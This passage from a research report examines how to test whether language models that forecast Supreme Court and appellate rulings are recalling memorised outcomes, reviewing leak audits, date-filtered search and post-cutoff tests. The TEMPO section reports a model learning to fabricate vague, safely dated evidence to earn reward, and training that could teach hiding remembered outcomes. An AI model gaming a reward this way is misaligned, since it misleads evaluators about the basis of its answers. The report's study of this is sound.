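Even so, a high score doesn't prove recall, because a model that always answers "reverse" will also do well on recent cases. The case name also gives clues. The party that asked for review usually comes first, so a title beginning "United States v." suggests that the government did. A stricter test would check whether the model can identify the affirmances. The evaluator could also try the same prompt on cases decided after the model's release. If the model beats the always-reverse rule only on the older cases, memory is the likely reason.

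A low score is even harder to interpret. A model may fail to recall a result from the case name alone but still lean the right way once the briefs supply the details, and the formula above shows how much a partial memory can help. In another prompt from the same study, the model must quote the majority opinion word for word. A correct quotation is strong evidence that the model trained on the opinion or on text that quoted it, but a model that fails could still have learned the outcome from a headline.

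In *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025) had models sort 8,419 Supreme Court decisions by topic. The best accuracy was 82% with 15 broad topics and 62% with 279 narrow ones. The models read the text of the opinions, often cut short, and could get the topic from there. Ortega and colleagues did not ask about cases by name, disguise them, or compare older decisions with newer ones, so despite the paper's title, the scores don't show whether the models had memorised any cases. The scores don't show forecasting ability either, since the models were labelling finished opinions, and one of the sample opinions in the prompts states that the Court affirmed.

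### Replacing names and citations

If a model relies on a case's name to recall the result, its accuracy should fall when the name changes. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested this on CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions made from judicial opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites an earlier case, with the summary of that case's holding removed, and the model has to choose the missing summary from five options.

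GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.744 on 5,314 questions. Arvin then had a smaller model rewrite the passages with invented case names, dates and citations but the same legal reasoning. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell only to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Arvin takes this as some reassurance that the model wasn't relying on memorised cases, but calls the result "not conclusive".

That caution is justified. The rewriting changed only about 10% of a typical passage and left the answer options as they were, so a model that had memorised the passage could still have recognised it. The small drop isn't clear evidence of memory either. About 640 answers changed, with a net loss of roughly 85 correct answers if the drop in macro-F1 matches the drop in accuracy. Some answers might have changed after any rewording, and Arvin didn't test a version that kept the names but changed the same amount of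 other text.

CaseHOLD tests whether a model can recognise what a court has already held, using a passage written after the decision. It is also not a forecasting test, because a model could excel at it without being able to predict a pending case.

Disguising a case for a real backtest would be harder. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70% of the firms. It identified 61% when they also removed product names, and it did better with longer extracts. A Supreme Court brief is far longer than these extracts, and its facts are often unique. Anyone who has read the news would recognise a dispute over whether a 1977 emergency statute lets the president impose tariffs, even without the parties' names.

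Removing enough detail to hide the case would also remove information that an honest forecaster could use. The 2002 classification trees relied on the types of parties and the circuit the case came from. If a model did worse without these facts, it might be because it could no longer recall the outcome, or just because it had less useful evidence.

### Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff

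Evaluators often take a drop in accuracy at the training cutoff, like GPT-4's on the programming-contest problems, as a sign of contamination. Li and colleagues found a large drop on 477 questions from Metaculus. Nine models averaged a Brier score of 0.11 on questions settled before the earliest of their cutoffs, and 0.24 on questions settled after the latest.

Difficulty explains little of the gap between the earlier and later questions. Li and colleagues checked this against human forecasts made in the first two weeks of each question. These scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so people found the two sets about equally hard.

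A model's forecasts should get worse over time even without a leak, because it has more legitimate information about the months just before its cutoff than about the months after it. A comparison with humans can't rule out this other explanation for the decline. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that were all settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data. Four of the models still did better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score. An evaluator using the usual check would have concluded that all four were contaminated. Zhang and Stadie also prove that an evaluator can't separate leakage from this legitimate advantage using a model's scores alone, however many there are.

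Their main remedy is to look for a sudden jump at a model's cutoff, because memorised answers should stop there while background knowledge should fade gradually. When they compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with those that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time, GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. A second comparison, covering GPT-5.5 and three other models, found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff, but it could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

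This method needs many questions close to the cutoff. The GPT-5.5 result used 60 questions from the 90 days before the cutoff and 339 from the 90 days after. The Supreme Court decides few cases, and almost none between early July and the autumn, so there would be very few questions from the 90 days after a late-June cutoff.

Comparing whole terms gives more cases, but again the cases in one term may be harder to predict than those in the other. The FantasySCOTUS crowd's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points from October Term 2023 to October Term 2024, and a training cutoff can't explain that drop because the players are human. A model with a summer 2024 cutoff could show the same drop for the same reasons. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time could also see its accuracy differ by up to about 16 points between two terms of 56 cases through luck alone.

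A model's accuracy also depends on the kind of cases in a term. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) reports that four leading models predicted ideological splits too often in October Term 2025, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow grounds. A model would be less accurate in a term with more such cases, whether or not it had memorised the previous term's outcomes. A change in the Court's membership could also lower accuracy. When Justice Barrett replaced Justice Ginsburg in October 2020, a model with a training cutoff that summer had no record of Barrett's votes as a justice. Conversely, if the later cases are easier, a contaminated model may show no drop in accuracy.

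An evaluator can keep the cases the same and vary the model instead. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff they put at January 2025, with GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although they did about equally well on later questions. The questions can't explain the difference, but DeepSeek's more recent background knowledge might explain part of it.

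*DatedGPT* (2026) makes a closer comparison by training versions of the same model on text up to different dates, then using each version to predict stock returns from old headlines. The average return was 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) with versions trained only on text from before each year's headlines, and 33.0 with the latest version, which had trained on text from after the headlines. Researchers can make this comparison with a commercial model only if its developer has kept similar versions with different cutoffs.

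### Changing the facts so that the answer changes

An evaluator can look for signs that a model has memorised a result by changing the case so that the other side ought to win. In the tariff case, the evaluator could rewrite the statute so that it expressly lets the president "impose duties", then edit the briefs and the argument transcript to match. A model that works from the documents should now give the government a much better chance. If a model's forecast barely moves, it may be recalling the real decision.

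The model's forecast may also stay the same because the model makes little use of the facts. A model that gives every petitioner a 70% chance of winning would also give an unchanged forecast, without having memorised anything. The evaluator can check this by making the same kind of change to a case decided after the model's release. If the forecast changes in the newer case but not in the older one, memory becomes the better explanation.

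The main difficulty is knowing the right answer to the altered case, because no court has decided it. For a simple rule, such as a filing deadline, an evaluator can move a date and be confident about the result. But most cases reach the Supreme Court because lower courts or lawyers disagree about the law, and experts might disagree about the altered version as well. Zhang and Stadie list altered questions as a next step for measuring leakage but do not test them.

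The nearest legal example reverses a question instead of a case. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of Supreme Court decisions in which the later one overruled the earlier. They gave models the text of the later opinion and asked whether it had overruled the earlier case, then asked the same question the other way round, which changed the correct answer from "true" to "false". GPT-5 got 75% of the original questions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42%, but both got all of the reversed ones right.

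This was a reading task, not a forecast. The perfect scores on the reversed questions are weak evidence of either reading or memory, because the prompts included the year of each case and an earlier decision can't overrule a later one. The models could answer correctly just by comparing the two dates.

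## Instructions to ignore later events, date filters and leak audits

An evaluator can't easily remove the outcomes of old cases from a model's weights. It is easier to tell the model to answer as if it were still the forecast date, then check its explanation for later facts. Psychologists gave people much the same instruction long before evaluators gave it to language models.

### Hindsight in people and in models

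In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them nothing about the result and told each of the others that one of the outcomes had happened. People rated an outcome as more likely if they had been told it happened, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. People's view of which details mattered also changed to fit the outcome, and they were largely unaware of this.

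Judges show hindsight bias too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a prisoner's lawsuit to 167 federal magistrate judges and told different groups different outcomes of the appeal. They then asked which outcome had been most likely beforehand. The judges tended to pick the one they had been told.

The comparison with language models fails in important ways. Fischhoff decided at random who learned an outcome, so the difference between the groups measured the bias. An evaluator can rarely get a copy of the same model that hasn't seen the ruling. Many of Fischhoff's participants also heard a false outcome, whereas most of what a model has read about a ruling is true. In a backtest, hindsight can be mistaken for forecasting skill, whereas in a person assessing someone else's decision it looks like poor judgment. And people can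 usually say whether they know how a case ended, while a model's forecast may shift towards the right answer even if the model can't state the outcome.

### Telling a model what date it is

Li and colleagues call the instruction to ignore later events "simulated ignorance". They used their 477 Metaculus questions to test whether it works as well as real ignorance. They told all nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Three of the models, including GPT-5.1, had extra training to reason at length before answering. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on questions settled before and after their training cutoffs.

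They still did better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores overall. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because those events get more press coverage. Supreme Court rulings that make the news are probably more like the political questions.

| With the instruction to ignore later events | Six ordinary models | Three reasoning models |
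|---|---|---|
| Brier gap, answering directly | 0.064 | 0.086 |
| Brier gap, reasoning first | 0.067 | 0.097 |
| Explanations that mention no later facts | 98.2% | 98.8% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues give the gap as 0.13. That is probably the gap without the instruction, since 52% of 0.13 is about 0.07, close to the figures in the table.

The last row of the table shows why Li and colleagues distinguish between not mentioning later facts and not using them. They had GPT-4o check the explanations, and it agreed with human annotators on 94% of a sample of 36. Nearly all the explanations passed, but the forecasts on older questions were still suspiciously good. The gaps were largest for the reasoning models, even though their explanations were the cleanest.

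The paper's individual examples are less convincing than its averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratification votes by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, so it was openly using later facts. A Gemini model gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, and its stated reason was that such ceasefires are rare. Li and colleagues suspect that this forecast drew on the actual result, but a careful forecaster could have reached 4% without knowing it.

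The averages have a weakness too, because all the prompts used the same pretended date, January 2023. The older questions resolved within about 16 months of that date, and the newer ones more than two years after it, so the newer questions would have been harder for a model that obeyed the instruction perfectly. The human forecasters found the two sets equally difficult, but they had current news when each question opened. Some of the remaining 52% may therefore not be leakage.

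Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, tested whether models can keep later information out of their answers. In one test, they gave a model a pretended date before an unexpected event, such as a disaster, and asked exactly when the event happened. They counted only events whose dates the model could recall without that restriction. Even with an explicit instruction not to use later information, GPT-4o gave the true date 38% of the time when the pretended date was a week before the event, 9.5% when it was a month before, and 3.5% when it was a year before. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 98%, 94% and 72% of the time. The higher rates at short gaps matter for courts, because a forecast made at oral argument may come only weeks before the ruling. The test is a little unfair, though, because a question about when a ship ran aground already tells the model that it did.

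Another of their tests shows that fewer leaks don't necessarily mean more honest forecasts. The models had to predict share prices a year ahead. The instruction cut the proportion of GPT-4o's predictions that were suspiciously close to the real price from 87% to 7%, but the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491. The model had stopped giving the remembered price but still didn't forecast like someone working in 2022.

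### Splitting, dating and weighting an explanation

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, propose a way to measure how much of a forecast's written support comes from after the forecast date:

1. Split the model's explanation into claims, each a single fact that someone could check.
2. Sort the claims by type. Definitions and stable facts pass automatically. Statements of the outcome or its consequences fail automatically.
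3. Find out when each remaining claim first became public, using a web search if necessary, and fail any claim that became public after the forecast date. A vague date counts as the last day it could mean, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.
4. Weight each claim by its effect on the forecast.
5. Divide the weight of the failed claims by the total weight.

The third step is needed because models misdate events. One question, set as of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. The model's explanation dated his settlement with the US securities regulator to late August. The date check corrected this to 29 September, after the cutoff. Four of the explanation's seven claims failed, accounting for 46% of the weight.

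The weights are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way of dividing the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. Here the claims take the place of the people. The auditor shows the model different subsets of the claims and records the forecast it makes from each. A claim's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the claims already present, taken over every order in which the claims could arrive:

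Shapley value of claim *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(earlier claims and *i*) − *v*(earlier claims)]

where *v* measures the forecast that the model makes from a given set of claims.

In an invented example, a backtest of the tariff case is dated 5 November 2025, and the model's explanation contains three claims. Claim A is that the Federal Circuit ruled against the government, claim B is that the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three, and claim C is that the Supreme Court affirmed the Federal Circuit. The model's estimate of the chance that the government loses is 50% with no claims, 60% with A alone, and 100% with B or C, whatever else it reads. The table shows how many percentage points each claim adds.

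| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Average | 3.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

B and C are leaks, so about 93% of the weight is contaminated. A simpler audit that deleted one claim at a time would have missed this, because C still reveals the answer when B is deleted. The drawback is the amount of computation, since an explanation with 20 claims has more than a million subsets. Zhang and colleagues therefore test every subset only when there are eight claims or fewer, and otherwise estimate the values from a sample of at most 1,200.

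They also built TimeSPEC, a system that uses these checks to repair a forecast. The model searches for evidence with a date filter and writes a first forecast. A checker removes the claims that fail, and the model tries once more without them. Finally, it makes a new forecast from the question and the remaining claims.

The team compared TimeSPEC with three simpler methods on 100 legal cases, using an open model, Qwen3.5-35B.

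| Method | Weight on leaked claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later events | 11.7% | 0.185 |
| Instruction, plus claim checks without search | 5.6% | 0.187 |
| Instruction, plus date-filtered search | 32.5% | 0.165 |
| TimeSPEC | 5.9% | 0.182 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing leaks barely lowers a model's scores on legal cases because precedents, statutes and procedural history are available before the ruling, so the model needs little later knowledge. But the scores would also barely change if memorized rulings still influenced the forecasts. The same weights produce the final forecast, and the prompt still contains the question and the background, so a memorized ruling can still affect the forecast after a sentence about it is deleted. In a separate task of ranking shares during the COVID-19 crash, filtering clearly lowered the model's performance,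 so it can remove some hindsight, but this doesn't show that filtering removed all hindsight in the legal cases.

### The Hargress appeal

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the audit with Joyce Hargress's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit over disability benefits, although they describe their legal test set as Supreme Court cases. They set the forecast date at 29 December 2017 and asked for the probability that she would win. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against her on 27 February 2018, so the outcome counts as 0.

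With only the instruction to ignore later events, the model gave a probability of 0.00. All five claims in its explanation described the court's decision, so the audit measured 100% contamination. After filtering, TimeSPEC gave 0.15. The contaminated forecast gets the better Brier score because its squared error is zero, compared with 0.0225 for the filtered one.

The same thing would happen over many cases, and a scoring rule can't correct for it. If 15% of such appeals succeed, a calibrated forecaster who says 15% every time will average a Brier score of 0.1275, while a model that remembers every result will average zero.

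A published ruling against Hargress was already publicly available on the forecast date, 29 December 2017, which complicates the example. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Joyce Hargress v. Social Security Admin* (2017), the court had affirmed the denial of benefits on 6 November, more than seven weeks earlier. According to Justia's *Hargress v. Social Security Administration* (2018), the court later withdrew that opinion on its own initiative and issued a replacement that affirmed again and added a discussion of a doctor's form.

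The audit therefore seems to have gone wrong. The model dated the decision to 11 January 2018, which matches neither opinion. It also wrote that the court had found substantial evidence for the agency's decision, but the court had already found this in its first opinion, according to Justia's *Hargress v. Social Security Administration* (2017), so the fact was public before the forecast date. The model may well have been recalling the case from its training. But a forecaster who had checked the court's website would have given Hargress almost no chance, so 0.15 wasn't the honest forecast either.

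### Training a model to avoid later facts

In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to train a model to use only evidence available by the forecast date, so that its answers don't need filtering afterwards. For each old case, the model writes 12 answers, each with a dated list of evidence, some reasoning and a forecast. A second model checks whether the dates are plausible. If any of the 12 answers cites later evidence, the training mainly rewards fewer leaks. An answer with *n* leaked claims gets exp(−0.5*n*), which is 1 for no leaks, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. Accurate forecasts earn a reward only when none of the 12 answers has a leak.

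Zhang and Stadie trained two open Qwen models this way and tested them on 100 American court cases. The share of leaked claims fell from about 2% to 0.7% in one model and 0.6% in the other. Their Brier scores improved from 0.243 to 0.196 and from 0.325 to 0.259.

The model may have seen the outcomes of its training cases. If it remembers a ruling but lists only old precedents as evidence, it still earns the full reward for accuracy, so training could teach it to hide what it remembers. Under an early version of the reward, the model learned within 50 training steps to make up vague evidence with safe dates. Zhang and Stadie later added rewards for citing more evidence and reasoning at greater length, but their checker still tests only whether the dates are plausible, not whether the evidence is true.

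Zhang and Stadie also gave the untrained models 90 federal appeals decided in February and March 2026, after both models' training cutoffs. The Brier scores were 0.293 and 0.353, worse than forecasting 50% every time. Zhang and Stadie treat TEMPO's better scores on the old cases as confirmation that it predicts from valid precedent. Li and colleagues treat the same kind of gap between old and new questions as a sign of leakage. The comparison can't show which interpretation is right, because both the cases and the model differ. Running the trained models on the 2026 appeals would be a better test.

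### Real and invented leaks in *Luther v. Berryhill*

Zhang and Stadie show how four methods handled Carol Luther's appeal over disability benefits. The forecast date was 4 June 2018, and Luther won.

| Method | Chance of Luther winning | Squared error | Claims counted as leaks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.30 | 0.49 | 50% | Later rulings against Luther |
| Date-filtered search | 0.65 | 0.12 | 20% | Included the ruling in the case |
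| TimeSPEC | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0% | A workplace arbitration |
| TEMPO | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% | Precedents on deferring to agencies |

In the first run, the model cited three later events. A federal court in Minnesota ruled against Luther on 29 June 2018, the Eighth Circuit affirmed on 28 August, and Luther petitioned the Supreme Court on 1 October. Zhang and Stadie describe this as leaked knowledge of the case's history that made its forecast too low.

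At least the first two events appear to be invented. Judge Gleason (2018) wrote the opinion in *Carol Luther v. Nancy Berryhill* for the Ninth Circuit, on appeal from a federal court in California. The court heard argument in February 2018 and issued its opinion on 4 June, so the case could not have been before a Minnesota trial court later that month. A later Ninth Circuit (2019) ruling also cites *Luther* as that court's own decision. The petition is also doubtful because Luther had just won. The audit counted these claims as leaks because they carried late dates, although an invented ruling doesn't show knowledge of later events.

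The second run contained a real leak that the audit missed. One claim stated that the Ninth Circuit had reversed the denial of benefits, in wording very close to Justia's *Luther v. Berryhill, No. 16-55987 (9th Cir. 2018)* (2018). The date-filtered search had apparently returned the answer. The model dated the ruling to 1 April 2018, two months too early, and the checker accepted the claim. The claim would have passed even with the correct date, because Zhang and Stadie set each forecast date to the day the outcome became public and allow evidence from that day. The checker instead flagged a Supreme Court decision from later in June about another agency's judges. Although the leaked claim stated the outcome, the model gave Luther only a 65% chance of winning.

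The two runs with no recorded leaks are hardly better as legal analysis. TimeSPEC got the best score, but its evidence was about a dispute unrelated to Luther's, an arbitration over a memo disciplining an administrative law judge (an official who decides benefit claims). TEMPO cited *Astrue v. Ratliff* as a precedent on the meaning of "disability", though that case was about attorney's fees.

Neither run mentioned the issue that decided the appeal. The Department of Veterans Affairs had rated Luther 100% disabled, and the administrative law judge had not explained how she weighed that rating. A forecaster could have spotted the issue before the ruling, because the Ninth Circuit had said in 2002 that such ratings ordinarily deserve great weight.

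### Searching the web as of an earlier date

The problem with the *Luther* search also appeared in a larger test. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 827 questions that resolved after all of their training cutoffs, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. Leaked claims carried at most 0.6% of the weight without search, but 17% to 19% with a search restricted to pages from before the forecast date, so those leaks must have come almost entirely from the search results. TimeSPEC reduced the share to between 3% and 4%.

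A date filter relies on the date that a search engine assigns to a page, which may be wrong or record only when the page first appeared. A legal website might open a page on the tariff case in September 2025 and add the result the following February. If the search engine still dates the page to September, a search for material from before the oral argument can return the ruling. In one of the share-ranking examples in *TEMPO*, a search limited to dates before December 2019 returned spending figures for 2025.

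Daniel Paleka and colleagues also warn against relying on date-restricted search in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Even a perfect date filter would not stop later events from affecting how results are ranked. Suppose a little-read blog post from October 2025 set out the argument that later persuaded the Court. If people link to it after the ruling, a search engine may move it to the top of the results. The post predates the forecast, so it passes the filter, but a forecaster searching in November would probably not have found it.

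These leaks make it hard to tell how much search helps with legal forecasting. Date-filtered search gave the best Brier scores on court cases in both *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* and *TEMPO*. In *TEMPO*, the scores were 0.125 and 0.110, compared with 0.243 and 0.325 for the same models with only the instruction to ignore later events. Some of that improvement may come from useful background and some from pages that report the ruling. For Supreme Court cases, an evaluator can avoid the problem by turning search off and supplying the briefs and the argument transcript, whose dates are on the docket.

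### Models trained only on older text

If a model's training text really ends before the forecast date, it can't contain the ruling. This is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction to ignore later events. Researchers have built several families of such models, including DatedGPT.

The main objection is cost. Zhang and colleagues point out that this approach requires a new model for each cutoff and works only with models that researchers control. It is somewhat more practical for court decisions because one model can cover a whole term. A model whose training text ended in September 2025 could forecast every case of October Term 2025 if the evaluator supplied the briefs and transcripts. About 15 models, one for each term, would cover the roughly one thousand decisions that Stiglitz counts since October Term 2010.

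Those models would have to be cheap to train, so they would probably be much weaker than the best commercial ones. Their scores would show how well a small model can predict the Court, which may be a poor guide to how well a large one can. Older models would also have less text to learn from, so if accuracy rose between the 2010 and 2024 versions, the cause might be better training data or a more predictable Court.

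The training text must also be correctly dated, because misdated web pages can get into a training set just as they get into search results. The evaluator has to control every stage of training after the first as well. If a newer model writes the examples that teach the older one to follow instructions, those examples may contain information about later events. An evaluator could check for both problems by asking the finished model about famous events from just after its cutoff.

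### What an explanation can reveal about a forecast

Date-limited models avoid a problem that arises in every audit of an ordinary model, which is that the written explanation may not reflect how the model made its forecast. If the explanation includes a correct, specific fact from after the forecast date, that is good evidence that the model had access to later information. An explanation without such facts is only weak evidence that it didn't. Li and colleagues note earlier research in which reasoning models often used hints without mentioning them.

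The Shapley values measure how the model responds to different claims, which is supposed to connect the explanation to the forecast. But in the legal task, the prompt for every subset of claims also includes the name of the case and the parties. A model that remembers the ruling from the name will use that memory even when the prompt contains no claims.

Suppose that, from the case name alone, an uncontaminated model would give the government a 50% chance of losing the tariff case, and a contaminated model gives 90%. The contaminated model's explanation contains a single claim, that the Federal Circuit ruled against the government, which raises its forecast to 92%. The audit gives that claim all the weight because it accounts for the whole two-point change. The claim was public in August 2025, so the audit finds no leakage. It misses the 40 points that came from memory because they are already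 in the starting forecast.

Zhang and colleagues checked their measure against questions that the models couldn't have seen. When the models had no search, the measure was close to zero on those questions and five to nine times higher on older ones. So the audit raises few false alarms on new questions and detects some leaks on old ones. The check doesn't show how many leaks the audit misses, because nobody knew how much each older forecast had depended on memory.

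The experiment with planted news reports, described in the previous section, could test this. An auditor could examine explanations from the copy of the model that had read the outcomes and the copy that hadn't, without knowing which was which. If the informed copy's explanations showed no more signs of a leak than the other's, the audit would have missed a large leak known to be there.

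## Language models tested on decisions made after their training

A language model can't have memorised a court ruling that came after its training ended. By 2026 several teams had used this fact to test models on recent terms of the US Supreme Court. Stiglitz trained a model on the justices' past votes and tested it on October Term 2024. Amit Haim and colleagues, in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026), prompted general-purpose models about October Term 2023. Stillwell and Harrington tested four commercial models on October Term 2025.

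Two articles gave forecasts from smaller exercises while cases were pending. The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) reports what three legal AI products predicted in *Chatrie v. United States*. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) includes forecasts from the magazine's own tool, SCOTUSbot.

| Test | Models | Cases | Protection against hindsight |
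|---|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz | Llama 3.1 70B, with further training | 56 from OT2024 | Meta released Llama 3.1 before the term, and Stiglitz held back the term's votes |
| Haim and colleagues | Several general-purpose models | OT2023 | Each model's training cutoff, if it came before the rulings |
| Stillwell and Harrington | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 | Every argued case from OT2025 | Developers released all four before the term |
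| National Law Review | CoCounsel, Harvey, Lexis Protégé | *Chatrie* | Publication before the ruling |
| The Economist | SCOTUSbot | Headline cases from OT2025 | Publication before the rulings |

### Training a model on past votes

Stiglitz began with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024. For each case since October Term 2010, he tried to collect the lower court's decision, the briefs from the parties and outside groups, and the argument transcript. These documents contain a great deal that has no bearing on the result, and a model trained on all of it may learn quirks of the training cases. He therefore had other language models extract the features most likely to matter:

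- what was at stake in the law, including the consequences for courts and other institutions of choosing one rule over another
- how often each justice questioned each side, how favourable or hostile the questions were, and the order of interruptions
- basic facts such as the lower court, the issue area and the procedural stage

He then fine-tuned Llama, training it further to predict from the features of a case and the name of a justice whether that justice would vote to affirm or reverse. He used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, so the job took only three or four hours on a single processor. The training data ran from OT2010 to OT2023.

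To forecast a vote, the model processes the same case several times, each time with a different random part of its network switched off. The average of the results is the probability that the justice will vote to reverse.

### From nine votes to one case

The model forecasts each justice's vote separately, so Stiglitz needed a way to combine the nine probabilities into one for the case. Multiplying them as if the votes were independent would be wrong, because a factor the model did not account for, such as a flaw in the lower court's reasoning, may push several justices the same way.

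He used a simulation that links the votes. It works like this:

1. Draw one random number, *M*, that affects every justice.
2. Draw another random number, *ε*, for each justice separately.
3. Combine them as *z* = √*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ε*, where *ρ* sets how strongly the votes are linked, from 0 (independent) to 1 (completely linked).
4. Count a vote to reverse if *z* falls below a threshold, which is set so that this happens as often as the justice's own probability requires.
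5. Record a reversal if most of the justices voted for one.

The case probability is the share of 10,000 such trials that end in reversal. All the random numbers come from a normal distribution, the bell curve. Statisticians call this method a one-factor Gaussian copula.

Suppose that each of the nine justices has a 60% chance of voting to reverse. The probability that the Court reverses then depends on *ρ*:

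| Link between votes (*ρ*) | Probability that the Court reverses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 60% |

When justices vote independently, their surprise votes tend to offset each other, so a small lean among the nine supports a fairly confident forecast of the outcome. Surprise votes offset each other less when the votes are correlated, so a model that treated them as independent would be overconfident about cases even if its probabilities for individual votes were perfectly calibrated.

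### What the model got wrong

The model was right in 46 of the 56 cases (82%). It predicted affirmance in nine cases and was right in seven, but the Court affirmed in 15, so the model missed more than half of the affirmances. Stiglitz thinks the model defaults to reversal, the more common result, when it finds only weak evidence in the case.

The model wrongly predicted reversal in some cases that the Court unanimously affirmed, including *TikTok v. Garland*, where the Court upheld a law that could have banned the app, and *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, an immigration case that the Court decided on jurisdictional grounds. Stiglitz lists five such misses, but his breakdown by vote margin shows 87% accuracy on 23 unanimous cases, which implies only three misses in total.

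The same breakdown compares the model with the FantasySCOTUS crowd.

| Final vote | Cases | Model correct | Crowd correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 87% | 87% |
| 8–1 | 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 7–2 | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 6–3 | 9 | 89% | 89% |
| 6–2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5–4 | 8 | 75% | 75% |

The model's advantage amounts to one 8–1 case and one 7–2 case. Apart from those cases, the two had the same success rate at every vote margin, which suggests that some kinds of case are hard for both.

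The 6–3 cases were easy to predict because many of them divided the justices along familiar ideological lines. This probably also explains why the model correctly predicted 90% of the decisions issued in June, compared with 67% of those issued from March to May. The Court tends to leave its most controversial cases until June, and Stiglitz argues that controversial cases are often predictable.

The model predicted the votes of Justices Sotomayor and Jackson most accurately (86%) and Justice Alito's least accurately (67%). There were only about 56 votes for each justice, so most of the differences between justices could be due to chance.

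### Whether the probabilities were calibrated

Stiglitz reports a Brier score of 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. He also reports the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency across bands of similar forecasts, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band. If the forecasts in one band average 65% and the justices voted to reverse 72% of the time, that band has a gap of seven points. Across ten bands, the average gap for votes was 5.8 points, which is good for a model of this kind.

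For cases, the gap was nine points across three bands, and most of it seems to come from the model underestimating reversals. The model gave reversal an average probability of about 65%, but the Court reversed in 73% of cases, a difference of about eight points. The model was also right in every case where it was at least 75% confident. Stiglitz treats this as a sign that the model's confidence indicates when it is likely to be right, but a calibrated forecaster should get some of those cases wrong.

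He doesn't give the number of confident forecasts. If they followed the bell curve he fits to them, there were about 14, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get all 14 right roughly one time in ten. The model may therefore have been somewhat underconfident, or it may have been lucky.

### What oral argument added

Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without any features from oral argument. This is an ablation study, which measures the value of one part of a system by removing it.

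| | With argument | Without argument |
|---|---|---|
| Votes correct | 74% | 70% |
| Cases correct | 82% (46 of 56) | 71% (40 of 56) |
| Affirmances correctly predicted | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Reversals correctly predicted | 39 of 41 | 37 of 41 |

Without the argument, the model got one fewer case right than it would have by predicting reversal every time, so the lower-court decision and the briefs, as the extracting models summarised them, were of little use on their own for picking the winner. Kaufman and colleagues found much the same with older methods and cases from 2005 to 2015, which makes the result more believable than if it rested on a single term.

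Giving the model the oral argument raised its accuracy by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but made little difference for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Stiglitz suggests that some justices may reveal more through their questions, and that others may have views that are hard to infer from the rest of the case. Gorsuch seems to fit the second explanation, because the model correctly predicted only about 55% of his votes without the argument. But ten points is only five or six votes per justice, so the differences between justices may be noise.

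The four-point gain on votes is also no larger than the effect of a data error. Early in the project, Stiglitz found that some of the training data was malformed, and fixing it raised accuracy by two to four points. Training each version several times and comparing the averages over several terms would be a stronger test.

Even a reliable gain would show only that oral argument helps people predict votes, not that it changes them. A justice who decided while reading the briefs may still ask hostile questions of the side she plans to vote against. Stiglitz connects his result with Chief Justice Roberts's remark that argument is "terribly, terribly important", but Roberts was talking about how the justices decide.

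### Two ways hindsight could have entered

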